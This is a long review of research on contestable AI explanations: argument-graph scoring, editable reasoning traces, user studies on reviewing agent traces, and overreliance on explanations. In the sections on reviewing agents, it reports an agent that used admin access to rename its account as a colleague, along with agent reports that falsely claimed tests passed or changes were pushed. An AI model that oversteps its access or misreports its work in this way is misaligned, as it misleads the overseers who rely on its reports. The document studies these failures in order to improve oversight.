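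The method comes from Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*. Their prompt asks the model how true each argument is and how well it supports or attacks its target, all in one number. A rule called DF-QuAD then calculates the claim's final strength. It first combines the supporters, with strengths s₁, s₂ and so on, and the attackers, with strengths a₁, a₂ and so on:

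S = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…

A = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…

S or A is 0 if there are no arguments on that side. If b is the claim's base score, then

final strength = b + (1 − b) × (S − A) if S is at least A

final strength = b − b × (A − S) if A is larger

Suppose the claim is "The manufacturer must repair Maya's screen for free", with a neutral base score of 0.5. The supporter "The warranty was in force" has a score of 0.8, and the attacker "Maya opened the case" has 0.4. The final strength is 0.5 + (1 − 0.5) × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.70. Freedman and colleagues count anything above 0.5 as true, so the claim counts as true.

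But Maya knows that she dropped the laptop, which makes an unexpired warranty a weaker reason than the model assumed. She lowers the supporter's strength to 0.3. The attacker is now stronger by 0.1, so the claim's strength falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45, and the verdict changes to false.

Next she attacks the objection about the case with "The terms allow owners to add memory", scored at 0.5. The same formula reduces the objection from 0.4 to 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The claim rises to 0.55 and counts as true again, although nothing on the graph shows that the warranty covers a dropped laptop. With a neutral base score, the verdict depends only on whether the support outweighs the objections, so a claim with weak support can count as true if the objections are even weaker.

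Freedman and colleagues prove that under DF-QuAD, adding a supporting argument, or raising the score of one, never weakens the claim, though it may have no effect. If one supporter has a score of 1, S is 1 regardless of the others, so moving their sliders does nothing. Repeating an argument, however, can change the claim's score. If Maya had left the objection alone and added a reworded copy of her 0.3 supporter, S would have risen to 0.51 and the claim to about 0.56.

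The choice of formula also affects the result. ArgLLM-App offers two alternatives to DF-QuAD. One, quadratic energy, adds up the supporters' strengths, subtracts the attackers' and uses the square of the total to set how far the claim's score moves. With Maya's original scores, it gives 0.57, compared with 0.70 under DF-QuAD. The formulas can also disagree on whether a claim is true. If a claim starts out neutral and has two supporters at 0.5 and an attacker at 0.9, it is rated false under DF-QuAD (0.425) but just true under quadratic energy (0.505). An interface should show which formula it uses and avoid presenting a narrow result as a firm verdict.

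### Edits that last, and edits the model can refuse

In ArgLLM-App, an edit affects only the claim on the screen. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) presents ArgEval, which keeps edits for later cases. A language model uses policy documents, such as clinical guidelines, to build one general graph of arguments for each possible decision. Each argument has a condition, for example that the patient is elderly. For a new patient, a model extracts the relevant facts from the notes. The program then removes the arguments that don't apply and calculates the result with DF-QuAD. If a doctor corrects an argument's score in the general graph, the correction applies to every later patient who meets that argument's condition.

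The researchers tested this on 360 invented patients with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumor, and nine treatments. They picked a version of ArgEval with middling results and looked at one patient for whom it ranked two unsuitable treatments too high. They adjusted some scores for one treatment and clarified two definitions for the other. Across all patients, the share of recommendations that matched the reference labels rose from 80% to 88%. This shows that good corrections based on one patient's case can improve recommendations for others, but the researchers who made them had designed the system and knew the right answers.

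Glassbox is a chat system whose maps use either support and attack scores or probabilities. When a user edits one of these numbers, a formula recalculates the map at once, but it does not determine the chat reply. The model is told about the edits and instructed to adopt them or justify keeping its original map. In an example from *Glassbox*, a researcher asks whether to accept a fourth review request in a month. She raises the score for her available time from 0.60 to 0.90, and the recalculation raises the case for accepting from 40% to 52%. The paper does not name the formula it uses for support and attack scores. After she submits the edit with a comment, the model draws a new map without one of the objections, and the figure rises to 63%. An interface like this should show the two changes separately, because the user can check the first with a formula but has to judge whether the second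 was reasonable.

### Are these graphs faithful by construction?

Dejl and colleagues describe explanations drawn from such graphs as "faithful by construction". This is true of the step from the scores to the verdict. The formula uses only the displayed arguments, links and scores, so Maya could check the result with a calculator.

But a language model wrote the arguments and chose the 0.8, and the interface doesn't show why it chose that score instead of 0.6. Freedman and colleagues compare their graphs to decision trees, whose rules accurately describe how they reach a decision. However, the graphs start from arguments and scores that a model generated, rather than from facts such as income, which a decision tree for loans would use. If the model scores the arguments for hiring someone higher because of the name on her résumé, the user will see the higher scores but not the reason for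 them.

The claim's own base score can hide even more. Freedman and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 500 claims from medical exam questions. Accuracy was 74% when every claim started at a neutral 0.5 and had one argument on each side, so that the verdict depended on the arguments alone. It rose to 83% when each claim started from the model's own confidence in it, but that confidence alone gave 82%. In this test, the arguments added only one point to the accuracy of the model's confidence, and the graph doesn't show the reasons for that confidence. The arguments helped more in some other tests, adding four points for the model Mixtral on a set of common misconceptions.

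Errors can also occur before the formula runs. In the ArgEval case, the graph already contained the right reasons against surgery, but the model that extracted the patient's details did not identify those reasons as applying to a tumor in the thalamus, deep in the brain. The program removed them and applied the formula correctly to the remaining reasons, which produced a bad recommendation.

A more accurate label would be "This verdict follows from the scores below. An AI model chose the scores." A team can test what influences the scores by changing a detail that shouldn't matter, such as a name, and having the model score the arguments again.

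### Accuracy compared with ordinary reasoning

Computed verdicts can be less accurate than a model's ordinary answers. In *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, Han, Xiong and Ma (2026) tested the method behind ArgLLM-App on 2,186 true-or-false claims about the outcomes of debates, court cases and online discussions. The method was right 65.7% of the time, compared with 74.4% for the same model asked directly and 75.6% with step-by-step reasoning. The test used the version of the method that gives every claim a neutral base score, which is usually the weaker one.

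Han and colleagues' own version generates arguments from each speaker's point of view and takes the base score from a separate model. Its accuracy was 78.4%, only slightly better than the separate model's 77.0%. When that model was at least 80% confident, the arguments corrected 25 of its mistakes but introduced 33 new ones. The formula itself still seems useful, because accuracy fell to 75.1% when they gave a language model the same graph and scores and asked it for the verdict instead.

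*Glassbox* reports results for its two editable kinds of map on three sets of questions:

| Model and questions | Step-by-step text | Support and attack map | Probability map |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, common sense | 90.0% | 91.4% | 86.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, expert level | 20.2% | 19.7% | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, several facts needed | 84.6% | 79.5% | 85.5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, common sense | 85.8% | 86.2% | 85.8% |
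| Claude Haiku 5.5, expert level | 25.6% | 26.6% | 28.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, several facts needed | 84.6% | 82.8% | 84.3% |

Neither kind of map is consistently better or worse than text, but picking the wrong one for a task could lower the score by four or five points. Nobody edited the maps in this test, so the results show only the effect of the format, not what users can gain by correcting a map.

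### What happened when people made the edits

Vis-CoT has the largest reported benefit, a gain of 24 percentage points (from 68% to 92% accuracy) on 100 planning tasks that the researchers wrote, such as scheduling a conference. The gain was 17 points on school mathematics and 15 on questions that require several facts. The 24 participants, who had backgrounds in computing or related fields, used either Vis-CoT or a comparison display. Those who saw the ordinary trace could only accept the answer or have the model start again.

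People using Vis-CoT with Llama 2 reached 92% on the mathematics test, but the study had no group that solved the problems without AI. People who can do school mathematics can add the right calculation themselves, so some of the 92% may be their own work. Llama 2 is also weak by current standards. Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured 95% for the later Llama 3.3 on the same test without human help.

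Users' trust averaged 4.6 out of 5 with Vis-CoT and 2.8 with the ordinary trace. Pather and colleagues did not separate trust in right answers from trust in wrong ones, so users may have trusted the remaining wrong answers just as much.

Pang and colleagues tested HIPPO with 16 people. Each person used HIPPO for one personal dilemma, such as whether to take over the finances of parents with cognitive decline, and an editable text trace for another. On a seven-point scale, HIPPO raised people's sense of control from 4.19 to 5.75 and their awareness of the model's assumptions from 4.69 to 6.25. Their confidence in their own decision rose from 5.06 to 6.06, which was barely significant (p = 0.049). Caution about the answer did not change significantly, as seven people felt more cautious and seven felt less.

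The dilemmas had no right answers, so nobody can tell whether the extra confidence was justified. The study is more informative about how people edit. Participants rarely changed the reasoning unless HIPPO paused and asked them a question. One said of the text version, "I know that I can edit, but I don't know where to start." But another took the repeated questions as a sign that the model wasn't very good.

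Schröppel's own experiment comes closest to a test of calibrated trust. Eighty people each judged two right and two wrong solutions to school mathematics problems. If they rejected a solution, they wrote a correction and the model tried again. One group saw ordinary step-by-step text, and the other saw separate steps with labeled parts and clickable links between them. The second group found the system easier to use and more useful, but judged 62% of the solutions correctly, while the first group judged 68% correctly.

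That difference could easily be chance. It is more worrying that only 13 of the 37 people with the structured steps caught at least one wrong solution, compared with 24 of the 43 with ordinary text. Among those who did, corrections led to a right answer 36% of the time with structured steps and 60% with text, though this difference wasn't significant either. The structured solutions were about three times as long, which may have canceled out any benefit of the layout.

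| System | Who made the edits | What the researchers measured | Test of calibrated trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPPO | 16 participants | Ratings of control, understanding, confidence and caution | No |
| Vis-CoT | Participants in a study of 24 people | Accuracy, time, usability, overall trust | No |
| Schröppel's structured steps | Participants in a study of 80 people | Judgments of right and wrong solutions, corrections, ratings | Partly, with one combined accuracy score |
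| ArgLLM-App | Nobody | Only the accuracy of the underlying method | No |
| ArgEval | The researchers | Match with treatment labels | No |
| Glassbox | Nobody | Accuracy without edits | No |

### When the user's edit is wrong

An interface that responds to good corrections also responds to bad ones. The proof about DF-QuAD applies to any edit, so if Maya wrongly raises a supporter to 0.9, the formula will never lower the claim's strength in response. A model that continues from an edited trace might flag a false step, but it might also build a convincing argument on it. *Deep Interaction* warns of this, and Pang and colleagues add that users could steer the model with their own biases and end up more confident.

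In ArgEval, one doctor's mistake would affect later patients too. Before saving an edit, the program could recalculate a set of past cases with known answers and list every recommendation that changed. This would take little computation, because applying the formula doesn't require running the language model again.

Final accuracy alone can hide how many correct answers users spoil. Suppose people edit the reasoning behind 200 answers, of which 140 are right and 60 wrong. They fix 30 of the wrong answers but spoil 21 of the right ones, so accuracy still rises from 70% to 74.5%. At the same rates of fixing and spoiling, editing would lower accuracy for any model that is right more than 77% of the time. A model that is right 95% of the time would drop to about 83%. People might edit less if they saw fewer errors, but a team should measure whether they do.

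A trial therefore has to record each answer before and after editing, and count how many change from wrong to right and from right to wrong. Participants should also give their own answer first, as in Schemmer and colleagues' experiment. One group should get the editable display and another the same display without the editing controls.

Wrong edits may be too rare to study unless the researchers provoke some. In a few cases, they could give participants a fact sheet with a deliberate error, and tell them about the error afterwards. In Maya's case, the sheet might say the warranty covers drops when it doesn't. The researchers would then count how often people enter the false fact, how often the system challenges it, and how often people accept the resulting wrong answer.

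The team can test whether editing also makes people overconfident by showing each edited result to a second person who has the same fact sheet but didn't make the edit. If the editors accept more of the wrong results than these second readers do, but about as many of the right ones, editing has made them less critical.

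## Reviewing what an AI agent did

A user can correct a wrong step only after finding it, and finding it is harder when the AI has acted as well as reasoned. An AI agent is a language model that works toward a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Its trace mixes text the model wrote, such as plans and comments, with a record of its actions and their results, such as clicks, commands, screenshots and error messages.

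An agent's mistakes can also have effects outside the conversation. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code. The agent had administrator access to the chat. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. A reviewer would have to find the only two of its 98 actions that changed anything outside the agent, the renaming and the misdirected message.

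The same paper analyzes 95 failed runs in which several agents worked together. In the typical run, the error occurred 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the trace contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on it. A careful reader could have caught many of these mistakes, but only by recognizing the few lines that mattered. The percentages are rough because Claude, a language model, annotated the runs.

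### The aquarium passes

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) reports three studies of how people review such traces. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The agent was Magentic-UI, which browses the web, runs code and handles files. It shows its plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots.

In the first study, people ran three tasks at once using this display. One task was to work out how much a family of two adults and two children, aged five and two, would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets for four visits. The hard part is finding the right prices. After that, the user only has to multiply the cost of one visit by four and subtract the price of the passes.

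In six runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and used an estimate. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of those three reached the right answer. An estimate that is $5 too low makes four visits look $20 cheaper than they are, but the final figure looks as exact as one based on real prices.

The agent made other choices without pointing them out. Ticket prices varied by day, and the three people who noticed wanted to use the average, the highest or the weekend price. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents could claim a different price. Only two people noticed this assumption, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching.

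Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer, even though the researchers accepted the agent's default choices unless a participant asked for something else. One participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website and said this "kinda defeats the point", but decided to trust it anyway.

People did better at ordering a pizza, where only one of nine completed attempts went wrong. In that attempt, the participant believed the agent's text, which listed three items added to the cart, although the browser showed only two.

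### Three ways to summarize a run

The second study tested three shorter displays, which the researchers made by hand. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The citation design was a short text justifying the answer, with underlined phrases that opened screenshots. The specification was a checklist of requirements for the answer, followed by the agent's assumptions. The full trace was always available.

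Each person judged two wrong answers and one right answer with each design.

| | Flowchart | Citations | Requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers recognized | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Right answers accepted | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Average time per answer | 391 seconds | 390 seconds | 525 seconds |

The first row corresponds to 9, 12 and 15 of 23 judgments, so the flowchart and the checklist differed by only six judgments. Each design also had its own tasks, and the errors in the checklist's tasks may have been more obvious. The researchers also accepted "insufficient information" as a correct response to both wrong answers in the citation design, but to only one of the two in each of the other designs, which may have raised the citation design's score.

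People spent over two minutes longer with the checklist than with either alternative. They also consulted the original trace eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations. This extra checking could explain part of the checklist's advantage. The study is a good reason to test a checklist, but it is weak evidence that a checklist works better than a flowchart.

### Why a sensible process is weak evidence

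People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues propose that people treat a reasonable-looking process as proof of a correct result, and that a display of the overall process makes this worse by hiding how the agent carried out each step.

A flowchart for the aquarium task might have four boxes: find the pass price, find the ticket prices, multiply by four, and subtract. It would look the same whether the agent had found the youth price or guessed it.

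Reviewing an agent's process can give a reader good reason to reject its answer, but little reason to accept it. Suppose, hypothetically, that half of an agent's answers are wrong, and that its process looks reasonable for 95% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. A reader who sees a reasonable process should raise their estimate that the answer is right from 50% to only 54%, while one who sees a strange process should lower it to 20%.

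Participants did use the process to catch errors. In a task about hikes recommended by parents, one noticed that the agent had never checked whether the reviewers had children. When the checklist removed the process altogether, one person found the context "very torn apart", and others struggled to connect the separate items to what the agent had done.

### Faster and more confident, but no better at catching errors

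For the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the trace. A requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a red cross if the evidence contradicted it and a yellow question mark if its status was unknown. Clicking on a requirement or assumption opened the relevant text or screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, using this display for four and a copy of Magentic-UI's existing display for the other four.

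The researchers report the results as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the individual values, with a correction for small samples. People who caught a wrong answer took 271 seconds on average with the existing display and 230 with the new one. Dividing the 41-second difference by a spread of about 62 seconds gives 0.67, which the correction reduces to 0.65. The minus sign in the table means less time. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

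| | Existing display | New display | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds, when people caught an error | 271 | 230 | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Seconds, all answers | 233 | 221 | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Right judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence from 1 to 7, when people missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The confidence interval gives the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. Both intervals for time include zero, so the new display may not have made people faster. The medium-sized effect on time also applies only to errors that people caught. Across all answers, people saved about 12 seconds.

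The small gain in accuracy came from the right answers, of which people rejected two with the existing display and none with the new one. The paper's averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so overreliance was 46% with both.

The change in confidence is more worrying. With the existing display, people who accepted an answer were more confident on average when it was right (5.05) than when it was wrong (3.64), so low confidence was a useful warning of an error. With the new display, they were about equally confident in right answers (4.71) and wrong ones (4.82).

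The researchers acknowledge that the green ticks may be partly responsible. They based the ticks on the agent's own account, so the display showed a tick even when the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement. Participants also tended to check the easy parts, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. But they could use the browser freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden some of the difference between the displays.

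A separate experiment with 14 people had a similar result. For *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) first examined 96 web-agent runs and judged that only about a quarter of the steps mattered for checking the answer. Their tool picks out the web pages the agent relied on, highlights the evidence and opens each page live, with the agent's searches and filters still in place. In one run, the agent had searched for apartments in Highland Park instead of Detroit, which a user could see and correct immediately.

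People who got the answer right took 130 seconds with HANSEL, compared with 168 seconds using source links and an ordinary trace. Average confidence rose from 4.82 to 6.05 out of 7. When the agent's answer was wrong, people submitted the right one 68% of the time with HANSEL and 61% without it, a difference of two answers out of 28. The overall difference in accuracy was not significant either. Some participants checked only that the agent had taken the expected actions, not whether those actions were correct.

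### Finding a fact and judging the result

Several new tools make long traces easier to search. The dashboard in *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) separates an agent's reasoning, tool use and output files, and shows how long the agent spent on each. *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) presents VibeTrace, which draws a coding agent's run as a branching diagram with failed actions in red.

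*Graphectory Viewer* (Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand, 2026) shows an agent's run as a graph, merging repeated actions into a single node and coloring the nodes by phase, such as locating a bug or testing a fix. Across almost 4,000 runs, this turned traces that averaged 35,664 lines into graphs that averaged about 35 nodes. In *TraceView* (Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), the nodes are the agent's thoughts, actions and results, and users label the links between them. For example, if a test fails and the agent draws the wrong conclusion, a user can label that link "misinterpretation".

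| Viewer | Participants | What they did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentGUI | 8 | Looked up facts about a run, such as how long a step took | 93% right compared with 80%; 90 seconds per question compared with 145 |
| VibeTrace | 20 | Answered multiple-choice questions about what happened, where an error was or what caused it | 95% right compared with 76%; 44 seconds compared with 100 |
| Graphectory Viewer | 5 | Searched for runs with certain features, such as a command repeated 20 times | 84% right compared with 8% |
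| TraceView | 5 | Tried the tool and rated it | Median of 5 out of 5 for being more efficient than raw logs |

The first three rows compare each viewer with an existing log or dashboard. The very large gain for Graphectory Viewer comes from tasks that suit a visual search, and all participants used the older viewer first, so they had practiced before using the new one. Jyu and colleagues acknowledge both problems. The TraceView study had no comparison, and one of its five users gave the lowest possible rating for whether the graph made sense without guessing.

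No participant in these tests had to decide whether to accept an agent's result. VibeTrace's test comes closest, because some of its questions were about locating or explaining errors. But anyone answering a question such as "Where did the error occur?" already knows there was one. Red nodes also help only when an action visibly fails, such as when a command crashes. The agent's guess at the youth price was not a failed action, so it would probably look like any other step.

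A team can test the two abilities separately on the same run by asking "What youth price did the agent use?" and then "Is the final answer right?" People who can't answer the first question need better navigation, while those who find the price but still accept the wrong answer need the display to show that the price was a guess.

### What agents report about their own work

Many users read only the agent's final summary of its work. Developers interviewed by Yan and colleagues doubted these summaries because they often described actions without evidence. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such summaries with the recorded actions in 5,851 real coding sessions. The software around the agent records these actions automatically, so the agent cannot leave any out or reword them.

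The typical session had 59 actions, and the typical report made four claims. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the actions, so someone who reads only the report sees little of what happened. The omissions aren't a fault in themselves, since a report that mentioned every action would be as long as the log.

Some claims had no recorded basis. One agent reported "All tests pass", but it had only searched the test files and never run a test. Another reported it had pushed its changes to the shared copy of the code, but the log contained no push command.

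The study doesn't establish how common this is. A language model rated 35% of all claims as unsupported, but its ratings failed a check against human judgment. On a sample of 99 claims, the model's ratings matched a person's only 56% of the time. The model rated 67% of the sample as supported, while the person rated 36% as supported. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore draw no conclusion from the 35% and treat it as a lower bound. The person's 36% isn't an estimate for all claims either, because the sample included only claims that simple text matching couldn't settle.

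The researchers also asked whether agents' reports match the original plan more closely than they match the log. Suppose an agent planned to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but after the edit it searched the web instead. If it reports reading, editing and testing, all three claims match the plan but only two match the log. The score is the share of claims that match the plan minus the share that match the log, here 1 − 2/3 ≈ 0.33. Scores tended to be higher when runs departed further from their plans, with a correlation of 0.55.

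Part of that pattern follows from the formula. If the log contains every planned step in order, a report can't match the plan better than it matches the log, so the score can't exceed zero. The maximum possible score rises as the run departs further from the plan. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence of drift than it appears, though the result is still a good reason to compare reports with logs.

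### What the display should show

The display should make it hard to overlook the kinds of error that people missed in these studies. For the aquarium task, it might look like this:

| Item | Status | Evidence to open |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the annual passes | Found | The membership page |
| Adult day ticket | Found for one date, but prices vary by day | The ticket page for that date |
| Youth day ticket | Not found, so the agent used an estimate | The pages it searched |
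| Where the family lives | Assumed to be outside Washington State | The residency box it left unticked |
| Total savings | Uncertain, because it depends on the estimate and the assumption | The calculation |

The display should give each requirement one of at least three statuses: met, contradicted or unknown. It should also show the source of each status. A tick based only on the agent's account should be labelled "reported by the agent", and a tick based on a separate check should be labelled with the name of that check.

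The interface should show how each assumption affects the answer where the software can work it out, such as "Residents pay less, so the savings would change". It should list the assumptions with the largest effect first. Participants also wanted to change an assumption and have the agent redo the work, which makes sense when the right choice depends on something only the user can decide, such as whether this family will visit at weekends.

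An interface should show failed searches next to the answers that depend on them. In one HANSEL run, an agent used its general knowledge, rather than a page it had visited, to name the bar closest to a museum in Philadelphia. Showing "No supporting page" beside the bar's name would warn the user that the answer may be a guess.

Every claim should link to recorded evidence, and a claim about an outcome should link to the check that established it. "All tests pass" should link to the test run or carry the label "no test run recorded". *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents a graph that works this way. In its example, a coding agent adds a function and tests it, then realizes that the function has to handle missing data, fixes this and runs another test. The final message mentions one passing run, but the graph shows which test covered which behavior.

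LEDGER keeps the original records separate from the links between them, because a language model creates the links and can make mistakes. An interface should show users which parts are recorded and which are interpretation. The paper has two worked examples but no user study.

A separate list should show everything the agent changed outside its own workspace, such as messages sent, purchases made and accounts edited. For the agent in the simulated company, the list would have had two entries, including the renamed account.

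Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wrote the requirements and assumptions by hand in both studies that used them. A product would have to generate them automatically, and it could miss the assumption that matters most. When the list is empty, the interface should show "no assumptions detected", because the agent may still have made some.

To test the finished display, a team can use runs whose errors it already knows, including guessed values, skipped requirements and unwanted changes. For each run, the team records whether the display showed the cause of the error, whether the user opened that item and whether the user rejected the answer. If the cause is missing, the team should fix the software that builds the list. If the cause is there but users don't open it, the team can make it more prominent or add a prompt to stop and check. The team should also compare users' confidence in the wrong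 answers they accept with their confidence in the right ones, since the only clear effect in the third study was on people's confidence in answers whose errors they had missed.

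## Getting users to check instead of accept

Even when a display shows the exact step where an answer goes wrong, users may not look at that step or may not question it. In the agent studies, people using a better-organized display were just as likely to miss errors, and were more confident when they missed them. Designers therefore also have to consider what makes people check.

### Why an explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing

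People often take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that an AI system is competent, even though a language model can explain a wrong answer about as easily as a right one. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT why each of 12 wrong answers was correct for *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. It produced an explanation for every one, and only three of the explanations contradicted themselves.

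The researchers then gave 308 people eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. A fictional AI called Theta got half of them wrong. Its answers came alone, with an explanation, with links to three sources, or with both.

| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
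| Wrong answers accepted | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

When people saw only the answer, they accepted more wrong answers than right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. When Theta gave an explanation without sources, people rated its justification 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. Explanations also made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. After a wrong answer, 65% wanted to ask one if they had seen only the answer, compared with 28% if they had seen an explanation.

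Signs of agreement can have a similar effect. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged whether used-car prices were reasonable, with advice from an AI that had also assessed the photos and the specifications separately. People followed the overall advice more often when they saw that the two assessments agreed, although by design the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed. Seeing a disagreement did not change people's decisions. An argument map could mislead people in the same way, since three boxes supporting one conclusion look like three independent reasons even if one model wrote them all.

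*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of an AI's explanation separately from that of its answer. In the study, 27 students worked on visual puzzles that required completing a pattern of shapes. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then its explanation, and could revise after each. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% with the AI's answer and 48.8% with the explanation. Average confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer (3.66 to 3.61 out of 5) but rose to 3.81 with the explanation. No measured gain in accuracy justified that rise, though the group was too small to rule out a modest effect.

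In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people predict whether a student would pass a course or whether someone's income was above a threshold. Some saw only GPT-4o's prediction, while others also read an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People followed the AI more often with neutral explanations than with the prediction alone, and much of the increase with explanations seems to have come from people following wrong predictions. The researchers had not planned that last analysis, so it needs repeating, but the result would explain how people could follow a mostly accurate AI more often without becoming more accurate.

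### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they might gain, though not necessarily consciously. The time and effort needed to check an output is its verification cost. In simplified form, checking is worthwhile if

chance that the answer is wrong × chance that the check reveals it × loss avoided > verification cost

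Suppose Maya thinks there is a 10% chance that the AI is wrong about her free repair. Reading the warranty would reveal 80% of such errors, and sending the laptop off for a repair that isn't covered would cost her £150. Checking would therefore save her £12 on average. That is worth a minute of her time if the interface shows the relevant clause, but probably not an hour of searching through a long document.

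Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account with 731 people, who had to find the right exit from a maze. A simulated AI suggested one of four exits, and its accuracy was usually 80%. Its explanation was a highlighted path to that exit. If the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully could see the mistake.

The highlighted path made no clear difference to overreliance in small and medium-sized mazes, but it reduced overreliance in the largest ones (50 by 50 squares). Mazes that size are slow to solve, and following a marked path through one is much quicker than solving it.

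Another experiment replaced the line with written directions such as "left, up, right". These contained the same information but took more work to follow, and people accepted more wrong answers than with the line. The written directions seemed to work no better than no explanation.

The researchers also tried a line that turned blue after it crossed a wall. The 15 people who saw it accepted none of the wrong answers, but they made only about 45 decisions. The color also showed them the errors, so they didn't have to check for themselves. A product can mark errors this way only when software can detect them.

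In an experiment with 114 people, participants also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one. In the last experiment, 76 people could give up part of a 100-credit reward in exchange for an explanation. They gave up about 17 credits more for one in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions. This pattern fits the theory, but the credits were worth a few cents at most, so the amounts are weak evidence about serious decisions.

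The formula also implies that people will check less as models improve. If the chance of an error falls to 1%, checking saves Maya only £1.20. Skipping the check may be sensible for her, but the person who decides whether to check isn't always the one harmed by a mistake. If a loan officer saves ten minutes by accepting a wrong refusal, the applicant loses the loan.

### When an explanation contains something to check

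*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld) argues that explanations help only if they let users verify the answer. When an AI says which exit of a maze is right, a highlighted path lets users check, because a path that reaches that exit without crossing a wall proves the answer. A chart of the inputs behind a loan prediction doesn't let users verify the prediction, because the chart can describe the model correctly even if the prediction is wrong.

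Fok and Weld's account usually agrees with the cost-benefit account, but the two lead to different advice when the screen shows nothing the user can check. Higher stakes might persuade people to try harder, but if Fok and Weld are right, trying harder with the same explanation won't help. In Palod and colleagues' study, for example, participants earned money for correct judgments, but explanations still made them accept more wrong answers to exam problems they couldn't solve.

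A more pessimistic argument is that explanations cannot calibrate trust. If a model can write an equally convincing explanation for any answer, the explanation doesn't help the reader tell whether the answer is right. It can only make people accept more or fewer answers, whether right or wrong. The nearly identical ratings for Theta's right and wrong explanations support this.

The best evidence against the argument comes from another experiment by Cohen and colleagues. They gave 80 students ten logic questions from a law-school admission test with answers from ChatGPT-5, four of which were wrong. Students who saw only the AI's answer scored 48.5%, while those who also saw its explanation scored 72.5%. The explanation raised the share of right answers that students accepted from 62.5% to 89.2%, and the share of wrong answers that they corrected from 27.5% to 47.5%. Students could not have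 improved on both if the explanations carried no information.

Each group had only 20 students, and the paper reports the same test result for accuracy and for error correction, so at least one of them is probably a copying mistake. Explanations written by experts also did much worse, at 55.5%. But the difference from the visual puzzles fits the results with argument maps, where people also found statements about pictures harder to check. Cohen and colleagues suggest a similar reason but note that the models and explanation quality also differed between the tasks.

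The used-car study is compatible with the pessimistic argument, even though explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by 16%. This was a gain of about 3 percentage points, and the confidence interval for the odds ratio (1.00 to 1.33) just reaches 1, which means no effect. Most of the gain came from right advice, which people followed 74.6% of the time with explanations and 69.9% without. The AI was right more often than the participants, so anything that made them follow it more would have helped. For example, if people follow both right and wrong advice 10 percentage points more often, and 75% of the advice is right, their accuracy rises by 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 10 = 5 points.

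That argument seems to hold for the presence and fluency of an explanation, but not for content users can check. The remedies below are meant to make users engage with that content, and each has a drawback.

### Turning reasons into questions

An interface can ask users whether a reason supports a conclusion instead of telling them that it does. For example, "The repair is free because the warranty was in force" could become "If the warranty was in force, does it follow that it covers a dropped laptop?"

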